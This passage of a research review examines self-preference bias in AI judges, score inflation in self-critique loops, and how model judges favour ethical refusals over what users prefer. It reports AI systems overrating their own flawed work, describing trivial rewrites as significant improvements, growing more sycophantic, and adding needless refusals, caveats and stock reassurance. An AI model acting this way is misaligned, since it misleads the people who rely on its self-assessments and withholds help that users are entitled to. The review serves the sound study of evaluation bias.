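A text's perplexity is 4 if a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of 1/20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability.

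Most of the judges tested this way favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. At a given level of perplexity, most judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. On this account, a judge favours whatever text is most familiar to it, which happens to be its own. GPT-4 had the largest measured bias, but this explanation couldn't be tested on it because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities.

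An experiment on style by Chen, Wang and colleagues fits this account. They had a separate model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, then had the original judges choose again. When the style was meant to appeal to readers, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for a small Llama model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a large one. Style seems to explain a good part of the effect, though some of it remained.

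### Answers that are right or wrong

Quality is easiest to hold fixed when a computer can check the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

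- legitimate rate = cases where the judge picked its own answer and was right, divided by all cases where it picked its own
- harmful rate = cases where the judge picked its own wrong answer, divided by all cases where its own answer was wrong

When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on mathematics, the choice was legitimate about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it picked its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, it did so 73% of the time.

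Both results can hold at once because the rates have different denominators. If a judge's answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks its own answer in 88 of those and in 8 of the other 10, then 88 of its 96 votes for itself are correct, a legitimate rate of 92%. Its harmful rate is 80%, because it still picks its own answer in 8 of the 10 pairs where that answer is wrong.

The distinction also explains why studies disagree about whether stronger models are more biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues found lower DBG scores in larger models, while Chen, Wei and colleagues found higher harmful rates. Roytburg and colleagues connect the two measures:

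overall bias = (share of own answers that are worse × rate of picking them) − (share that are better × rate of rejecting them)

Suppose a strong model's answers are worse in 10% of pairs, and it still prefers them in 80% of those pairs, which is its harmful rate. This adds 8 points of bias. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of its better answers, that subtracts 4.5 points, leaving an overall bias of 3.5. A weak model that picks at random, and whose answers are worse in 60% of pairs, gains 30 points and loses 20, for an overall bias of 10. The strong model has less overall bias, but its harmful rate is 80%, compared with 50% for the weak model. For self-revision, the harmful rate matters more than the overall bias if developers use the judge to find failed revisions.

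A high harmful rate doesn't prove favouritism. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation may repeat it when checking the work, and might then approve the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### How much of the bias survives

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen teams, with their control group added. This gave 54 combinations of judge and task. In about half, the judge's preference for its own worse answers was no longer statistically significant once the researchers subtracted its preference for other models' worse answers. They report that the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

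That average includes cases in which the subtraction removed more than 100% and left a negative figure. If each of those counts as 100%, the average over all 54 results is about 86%, which doesn't change the conclusion much. The results for individual judges vary a great deal, however:

| Judge | Task | Picked own worse answer | Excess preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
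| Llama 3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Everyday requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The more capable judges, which developers are most likely to use, tend to have the largest remaining biases. Some of these estimates are based on few cases. For example, Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the mathematics problems in the analysis wrong.

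The negative result for GPT-4 is striking because the news summaries came from the study that made self-preference well known. With the control group, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked other models' inferior summaries far more often than their own. But it is doubtful that the summaries were well matched. For GPT-4, the other models were newer systems such as DeepSeek-V3, and two summaries counted as "equally bad" if GPT-5 judged both worse than the same reference summary, even if one lost narrowly and the other badly. If the newer models' summaries were usually better than GPT-4's, the control group removed too much of the measured self-preference. This problem affects any open-ended task, but wrong answers to a mathematics problem are easier to match because they are all incorrect.

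Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. In the rerun with the control group, this effect was inconsistent. On mathematics, the excess preference of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 with it, and that of Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may have helped these judges check answers in general more than it helped them check their own.

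### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Three experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with this rule on 79.8% of pairs.

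Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a vote only if the judge picked the same answer both times. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge picked its own answer minus the rate at which it picked a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias, at 30.7 points (74.1% minus 43.4%). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points (19.3% minus 42.2%).

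Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were in between. Model judges therefore don't always favour themselves, and a developer can't predict from a model's ability whether it will favour itself or others.

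The baseline in this study corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. When neither answer is the judge's own, each is equally likely to be the one whose wins they count, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order, but not for a judge that prefers, say, short paragraphs and also writes them. Such a judge would favour its own answers even if it had no tendency to favour them because they were its own. This makes little practical difference for circularity, since a critic with the same preference would also ask for short paragraphs.

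Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority instead of asking for one overall verdict. In four models with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by about 70%. The method requires only a new prompt, but on these figures most of the bias remains.

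### Telling the judge who wrote it

None of these tests told the judge who had written each text. Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On one of the two collections of articles, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so that they favoured whichever summary was labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

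*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test of ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, the test replaced model-written text with selections from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

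Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But other judges also tended to rate the strong selectors' choices highly. Adjusting for the general quality of each model's selections and for how strict each judge was left a self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating.

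They next took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one by another model, and had the judge rate each again, labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while its true source had almost no effect (0.02 points). Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised ratings by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "another" label lowered them by about 0.28, so most of the gap came from lower ratings for selections labelled as another model's.

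The judges reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for selections presented as its own and left the others unchanged, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings only for selections presented as another model's. In a second experiment, the ten models rated research proposals on a 10-point scale. Compared with the "another" label, the "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

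The labelling result is strong evidence because only the label changed. The result without labels is harder to extend to ordinary answers. Lists of ready-made items contain none of the phrasing that could make a text familiar, so the experiment could hardly detect a preference for it. Evaluators can deal with the labels easily. Unless the judging task requires information about who wrote a response, they should leave it out, along with indirect hints such as the draft and critique in the conversation.

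### What carries over to ethical responses

None of these experiments tested ethical responses specifically. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to apply to subjective tasks, because the probable causes, such as familiarity with a style, depend on how a model works rather than on the kind of question. The reruns by Roytburg and colleagues give this some support, since excess preference was statistically significant in 11 of 18 results on open-ended tasks, such as translation and everyday requests, and in 17 of 36 results on tasks where a computer could check the answer.

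In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that, as an AI, it couldn't see the objects around the user, whereas GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Similar caveats are common in ethical responses, and a critic looking for ethical faults may well ask for them.

Self-preference doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gain from revision, however. The same model writes the draft and the revision, so the preference skews the comparison only if it is stronger for one of them. If familiarity causes the preference, the draft could even have the advantage. The model wrote the draft in direct reply to the user, while the revision also depends on a critique. A judge in a new conversation doesn't see that critique, so the revision may be less predictable to it. Training a model on its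 revisions, as Bai and colleagues did, would tend to remove the draft's advantage, because the model learns to produce revised answers directly. The experiments described here all compared a judge's own text with someone else's, so they don't show whether self-preference is stronger for drafts or revisions.

The risk is more straightforward when a developer compares its revised responses with a competitor's or with answers written by people, because the judge's preference benefits only one side. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, describes a conflict of interest when a model evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself or of a closely related model.

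A program or an expert can check some parts of an ethical response, such as whether a helpline exists, a statement about the law is correct or first-aid instructions are accurate. Researchers could calculate a judge's harmful rate on those parts, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did for mathematics. The more contested parts, such as whether a refusal was justified or a warning was excessive, need reference labels from another source.

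For open-ended tasks, researchers have mostly taken those labels from other models, which is a serious weakness when the concern is circularity. Suppose a judge scores its own responses 0.8 points too high because they contain a long disclaimer, and the models that supply the reference labels overrate the same disclaimer by 0.5 points. The measured self-preference would be 0.3. If those models also overrated it by 0.8 points, the measured self-preference would be zero, but the judge would still be wrong by 0.8. Chae and colleagues' adjustment for quality has the same limitation, because it treats whatever the ten judges agreed on as quality. These methods can show that a judge is no more partial to a response than other models are, but only human labels can show whether people would agree with the judge. Roytburg and colleagues also call for human labels in future work.

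The control-group method could work for ethical responses with human labels, but it would need many of them. It requires prompts on which people prefer a reference response both to the judge's own response and to another model's. If each loses to the reference on 30% of prompts, and the two results are independent, both lose on only 9%. Finding 100 usable cases would then take about 1,100 prompts, with two human comparisons on each. The true number would probably be smaller, because both models will often lose on the same hard prompts and because drawing on several other models also helps. But each comparison would need more than one vote. The method uses only cases in which the judge's own response lost, and the Chatbot Arena figures show that when a model usually wins, a large share of its recorded losses may be voting mistakes.

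## Whether repeated self-critique raises scores more than quality

If a judge overrates its own drafts and its own revisions equally, comparing their scores cancels out the error. Repeated revision can lead the model to overrate its revisions more than its drafts, because each round gives it another chance to write something it overrates, and many loops keep a revision only if the model scores it above the previous version.

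### How a loop selects overrated text

Suppose a model scores its draft correctly and then writes a revision that is equally likely to be 1 point better, just as good or 1 point worse. Its score for the revision is equally likely to be 2 points too high, correct or 2 points too low, whatever the revision's quality. Of the nine possible combinations, four give the revision a higher score than the draft, and the loop keeps only those:

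| Case | True change in quality | Error in the score | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | +0.25 | +1.5 | +1.75 |

The model's errors average zero across all nine combinations, so it is an unbiased judge of its revisions. But it overrates the four revisions it keeps by an average of 1.5 points. Only two of them are better than the draft, and one is worse.

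The errors add up if later revisions retain the features that caused them. For example, a comforting phrase that the model overrates may remain in every later rewrite. If each change adds to the earlier ones in this way, nine rounds will on average raise the score by 7 points and quality by 1. If the errors don't carry over, an overrated version is instead hard to outscore, and the loop may reject real improvements.

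*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in loops where Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the loop's final score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

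For the best-scoring of K candidates, tested on fresh questions, they give the average overstatement as:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of the variance in those gains that reflects real differences, and κ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If σ is 5 points and h² is 0.5, the winner's measured gain overstates its real gain by about 2.6 points with four candidates and 4.4 with sixteen.

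Requiring the winner to beat the current version makes the overstatement worse when most changes do harm. If every rewrite lowers accuracy by 1 point and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 16% of rewrites will still appear to raise accuracy, by an average of 0.5 points. Harmful rewrites were common in these experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the one before.

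The loops often achieved real gains, especially in the first round, but the reported gains were larger. Answers in these tasks were either right or wrong, so the overestimates came from chance in a small question set and shrank as the set grew. Adding questions does not shrink an overestimate caused by a preference that the critic shares with the judge.

### Ten rounds of translation

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of self-revision, found that scores rose without a rise in quality. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini and three open models on translation, mathematics, and writing sentences that contain about 30 given words. Each model criticised and revised its own answers for up to ten rounds, and a revision was kept only if the model's own score rose. The study defined bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own text and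 the text's true quality, so the rise in bias from the draft to the last revision is the differential judge error.

For translation, the models listed the errors in each text and deducted 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so that scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. In most of the tests, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation stood in for true quality. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba into English by each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds:

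| Model | Model's own score | Human score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

GPT-4's scores for its own translations rose by 6.4 points while the human scores fell by 0.1, so the whole apparent gain came from a change in GPT-4's error as a judge. GPT-3.5's bias rose least, but only because it had rated its drafts nearly perfect and had little room to raise its scores. (Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of 8.4 rather than the published 9.62, which would make its increase larger.) One annotator and 50 texts are too few to rule out a small improvement, but a real gain of 6 points would have been hard to miss.

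One of GPT-4's translations shows how this happened. In the original sentence, a researcher says he has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are.

| Version | GPT-4's translation | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
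| Second revision | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

The draft mistakes the age of the mice for their number and gets their recovery backwards. The two revisions mostly swap in synonyms and fix neither mistake, yet GPT-4 gave its own second revision a perfect score.

GPT-4 was able to write a better translation, but it had lacked a critic that could find the mistakes. In another run, an external program compared its text with the reference and gave it the location and severity of the errors, but not the corrections. GPT-4's second revision then got the animals and the age right and included the recovery, and the human score rose to −1.

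The results were better on the sentence-writing task. GPT-3.5's first attempts included every required word only about 2% of the time, and this rose to around 20% by the fifth round. But GPT-3.5's own estimate of its improvement grew much faster, and the actual gains then levelled off.

Xu and colleagues also found that selection increased the bias without any critique or revision. Three open models each wrote several translations of the same text and picked the one they scored highest. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for Meta's Llama 2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral, and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek's model.

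In another experiment, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase a different system's translations in their own style rather than improve them. The paraphrases were worse by the automatic measure, but the models tended to treat them as improvements. This evidence is indirect because the originals were not the models' own drafts, but it suggests that rewriting a text can raise a model's score for it without improving it.

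### Essays that please their own editor

A self-critique loop can inflate scores even if it never rejects a revision. In Pan, He and colleagues' *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model acted as both author and judge of personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author's rewrite replaced the old version. Since the loop accepted every revision, any inflation had to come from the author following the judge's advice or from the judge seeing the earlier exchange.

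The researchers started with 23 human-written essays. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities and had three of them score each version, using the same marking guide as the model. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions, so they could not reward an essay for having changed. The same model also scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation.

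With GPT-3.5, the judge in the revision loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human raters also saw steady improvement in grammar and punctuation, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or eventually declined.

The same model's scores stayed close to the human scores when it read each essay on its own. This suggests that much of the inflation came from the shared conversation rather than from the model's general preferences. Pan and colleagues tested this further by showing the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds. Scores clearly diverged from human ratings when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different numbers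 of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 starting essays, this doesn't prove there was no gap.

The inflation was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores rose in the later rounds. Xu and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 model's bias levelled off after about five rounds, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing. More capable models may therefore be less prone to this problem, although GPT-4's scores in the translation test still rose by more than 6 points without any improvement.

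Newer models differ greatly in how readily they accept their own changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote the standing instructions that guide their behaviour, tested the new versions and decided when to stop. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts. One run lasted 101 rounds, in which GPT-4o often just replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" while describing the result as a significant improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about 70% of their drafts and always chose to stop, usually within a few rounds.

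Stopping early limits how far errors can build up, but the decision to stop rests on the model's own judgement. Rejecting more drafts doesn't by itself make the remaining ones better, because a model that picks one draft from many by its own score may pick the one it overrates most.

### Corrections that a program can check

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. They used prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft, and the program confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that a small edit would fix the error without breaking another instruction. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family also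 accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation with no indication of who had written the draft.

Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the model that wrote each draft rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Self-preference would have produced a positive gap, so the test found no sign of it. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected a fix to its own draft, it cited a flaw in the edit, such as a spoiled rhyme scheme, rather than a preference for the original.

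The comparison is imperfect because the other models differed greatly in strictness. The author models' rejection rates were between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four families, while the other models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test frontier models or broader revisions of style and argument.

The result also conflicts less with the translation study than it may seem. Every edit in the main test was a valid fix, so the test could show only whether models rejected good changes to their own work, whereas scores become inflated when a model accepts bad changes. A model that accepted every edit would have shown no self-preference on this test, but it would also have accepted both of GPT-4's failed attempts to translate the sentence about the mice.

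Score inflation is more likely with ethical responses than with these tasks. A required word is either present or missing, and adding it a second time achieves nothing. But a critic can nearly always ask for another caveat or a little more sympathy in an ethical response. The first request may be justified and the fourth excessive, but no program can identify the point where the additions stop helping. If the model keeps rewarding them past that point, the score will keep rising even though the response is no longer improving.

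### Evidence from ethical and sensitive responses

Most of the controlled evidence comes from tasks other than revising ethical responses. The original constitutional AI experiments did include ethical responses, but Bai and colleagues scored the four rounds of revision with preference models trained on human comparisons instead of having people score each round. The harmlessness score rose with every round, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. In the examples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, but the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They also warned that preference models become less reliable at high scores, which later revisions tend to receive.

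*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found the same early plateau on a question-answering test. Models revised their answers up to five times, but self-revision added almost nothing to accuracy after the first pass. If ethical responses follow this pattern, there is particular reason to doubt that a score still climbing in the third or fourth round reflects better quality.

The clearest ethical example comes from the second stage of constitutional AI, which trains the assistant to score highly with a preference model built partly on another model's labels. Bai and colleagues found that too much of this training made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea and explained why racism is harmful.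 It then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen.

That kind of reassurance would suit someone in distress, and a scorer might reasonably reward it there. But the preference model probably rewarded it almost everywhere, so training spread it to answers where it had no purpose. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of how models improve themselves, this is typical of training against a learned score, where true quality peaks and then falls if training continues.

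As remedies, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and used 16 principles rather than one when labelling responses. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, it tended to give one answer a probability close to 100%, so they also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The responses seemed better and more varied, but Bai and colleagues describe these improvements only qualitatively and do not report how often the stock phrases appeared before or after the changes.

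A newer experiment suggests that the effect of training on self-revised answers depends on which fault the model has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to have a known fault, then had each model revise its own answers and trained it on the results. Models that exploited loopholes in their tasks did so less often after this training, by roughly 10 percentage points on average. But sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, rose by 7.8 points. Training on unrevised answers left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that the revision step caused the increase. Results varied widely between runs, and across all their methods the increase in sycophancy was concentrated in models without prior instruction training.

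Africa and Mani also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. The effect grows with the number of answers. In their experiments, however, scores were usually almost unrelated to the fault, and training on a single answer often worked as well as training on the best of several. Selection can therefore amplify a preference for stock reassurance, for example, but training on a model's own output also changes behaviour in other ways.

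The most relevant recent test concerns emotional support, which raises many of the same issues as ethical advice. In *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), one model replied to simulated people seeking help while a second model, the judge, checked each reply against criteria from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. If a reply fell short, the judge explained why and the first model rewrote it. The same judge then scored the finished conversations.

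Human raters confirmed that these revisions helped. Sixty mental health professionals gave 420 sets of ratings to original and revised replies, without seeing the two versions side by side. They rated the revised replies significantly higher on six of seven scales, including empathy (4.37 against 4.09) and safety (4.43 against 4.03). A clinician on the research team also compared 48 pairs and found the revision clearly better in 30, about the same in 8 and somewhat worse in 10. This is good evidence that a critic with detailed professional criteria can improve sensitive responses, even when the critic's own scores are not enough to show the improvement.

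The clinician's complaints also revealed a weakness in the scores. Some revisions had replaced open questions with supportive statements, which gave people fewer chances to explain what they wanted to change. One of the judge's measures was the ratio of reflections, where the counsellor restates what the person has said, to questions. The judge had found an average ratio of 0.88 in good real counselling sessions and 0.37 in poor ones. Replies by OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol already had a ratio of 1.19 without a judge, and revision raised it to 5.62, partly by halving the number of questions. The judge scored this as progress, although the ratio was now more than six times that of the good human sessions.

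Kim and colleagues also tried up to four rounds of revision. The share of conversations that met the judge's quality threshold rose from 69% to 77% after one round, then to 84%, 87% and 88%. These figures are cumulative, so they could not fall, and random variation in the judge's scores would push some conversations over the threshold even if the replies did not improve. Only the judge scored the later rounds, so it is unclear whether people would have found those replies any better.

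## How human ratings of ethical responses compare with model ratings

Constitutional AI uses a model's labels in place of human labels for harm during training, but people judged the finished models. The headline results of Bai and colleagues came from crowdworkers, who made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, so these results are less circular than the training method might suggest. However, the crowdworkers' ratings depended heavily on their instructions. Later studies have also found that model judges rate refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than ordinary users do, and critiques often produce such refusals.

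### What the crowdworkers found

Each crowdworker talked to two models at once and, after every message, picked the better of the two replies. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters:

A's expected win rate against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of comparisons.

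Human ratings of a model trained only on the revisions, before the second stage of training, come closest to a human test of self-revision. Crowdworkers found this model less harmful than a helpful-only model, the kind that wrote the drafts, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. They also found it less helpful than both of those models.

The human ratings fit the trend in the preference model scores, confirming that training on revisions reduces harm but makes the model somewhat less helpful. They don't establish that every round of revision helped, because the model was trained on all four rounds together.

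The second stage, which trains the assistant on a model's harm labels, produced better results. Crowdworkers rated the finished assistants more harmless than the model trained on human harm labels. This strongly supports the method, but the ratings depend on what the researchers told the crowdworkers to reward.

### What the instructions rewarded

In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more harmless of two replies. They often picked replies such as "I can't answer that", which harm nobody, and models trained on those choices became evasive. For the constitutional AI tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained the objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

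Telling raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses can reverse a ranking even when the responses stay the same. Suppose model A is evasive, model B explains itself, and their replies are equally harmless on 80% of prompts. On the other 20%, A's replies are less harmful. Raters who consider only harm split evenly on the first group and choose A on the rest, so A wins 60% of all comparisons. Raters given the instruction choose B throughout the first group, so A wins only 20%.

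The model trained on human harm labels had a much smaller lead over the helpful-only model than in the earlier work, and the harmlessness score workers gave it fell in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was becoming more evasive and that workers were marking it down for this. They also used a language model trained to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. By that measure, the model trained on harm labels became steadily less harmful during training.

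The researchers had also switched to a different crowdwork platform, so the instruction may not explain the whole change from the earlier work. Still, the instruction suited the method being tested. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that is never evasive, and they found that revised responses were rarely evasive. They had good reasons for this goal, such as making the model's decisions easier to understand. But the crowdworkers were partly applying the researchers' preference, so the votes are not fully independent evidence that the public would prefer the same responses.

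*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study at Anthropic, also used crowdworkers. It tested whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list of principles. When training also included human labels for helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting model about as helpful as the ordinary constitutional model and nearly as harmless. Without those labels, the model grew evasive. For example, when asked about protecting something essential to its survival, it advised the user to "seek trusted human expertise". Its harmlessness score eventually fell because crowdworkers had been told to mark down evasive replies.

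The model that predicts harm ratings ranked this evasive version as the safest of the three. Kundu and colleagues concluded that the two measures capture distinct notions of harmfulness. Both notions came from people, since the predictor was trained on workers' ratings of how successfully they had provoked harm. A model's scores may therefore differ from human ratings because different people answered different questions, rather than because of a preference specific to models.

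The other study was Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*. It trained one model on principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on, and another on Anthropic's own constitution. Human raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The models' helpfulness scores were 2 Elo points apart, well within the margin of error. On harm they were 22 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% and was barely significant. (The direction is unclear, because the table calls this measure harmfulness and the text calls it harmlessness.)

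Raters saw little overall difference between the models, even though the models handled some sensitive questions differently. When Huang, Liao and colleagues asked whether murder should be legal, the model with the public's principles tended to argue against it, while the other tended to decline to discuss the question. Such a difference can fail to show up in an overall win rate if raters seldom encounter it or disagree about which approach is better.

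### From a critique to a refusal

How highly a judge rates refusals matters for self-revision because a critique often turns an answer into an explained refusal. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The draft recommends going at a busy time and taking small items such as candy. The first revision advises against theft because it is wrong and illegal, and suggests food banks or assistance programmes to anyone who can't afford groceries.

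The later rounds changed little. The third revision added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique was that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that the user was a child, and the fourth revision left the law out. The first revision clearly improved on the draft, but a judge that generally rates explained refusals highly would also reward a critic for producing one when a careful answer was possible.

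In *PowerBench* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on which responses were refusals about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. That agreement doesn't show whether model judges value refusals as people do, so researchers also have to compare the preferences of judges and people.

### Moderation bias

The main comparison is *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), which uses 49,938 user votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Each pair responded to a single prompt with no follow-up. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses sorted the answers into types with 88% accuracy. These types included ethical refusals, which turn down a request because it is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation of the model, such as having no access to current news. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B then judged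 the same pairs.

| Type of response | Users: won / tied / lost | GPT-4o: won / tied / lost | Llama 3 70B: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% / 31% / 33% | 46% / 9% / 44% | 50% / 3% / 47% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% / 41% / 51% | 31% / 19% / 50% | 27% / 15% / 58% |
| Technical refusal | 16% / 39% / 46% | 27% / 14% / 59% | 24% / 9% / 66% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when human users did. Pasch called this *moderation bias*, a model judge's tendency to rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do.

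Ties account for part of the difference. Ethical refusals lost about equally often with users and GPT-4o, but users declared far more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama. This shrinks the gap with users from 23 points to 12 for GPT-4o, and from 19 to 6 for Llama. Technical refusals score 35.5% with users and 34% with GPT-4o on the same count, so GPT-4o did not rate every kind of refusal higher than users did.

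Pasch also used regression to estimate how each kind of refusal changes a response's chance of winning. The regression controls for the length of both responses, how closely they resemble the prompt, and whether the competing response was a refusal or carried a disclaimer.

| Rater | Effect of an ethical refusal | Effect of a technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −32.2 points | −20.0 points |
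| GPT-4o | −11.5 points | −19.8 points |
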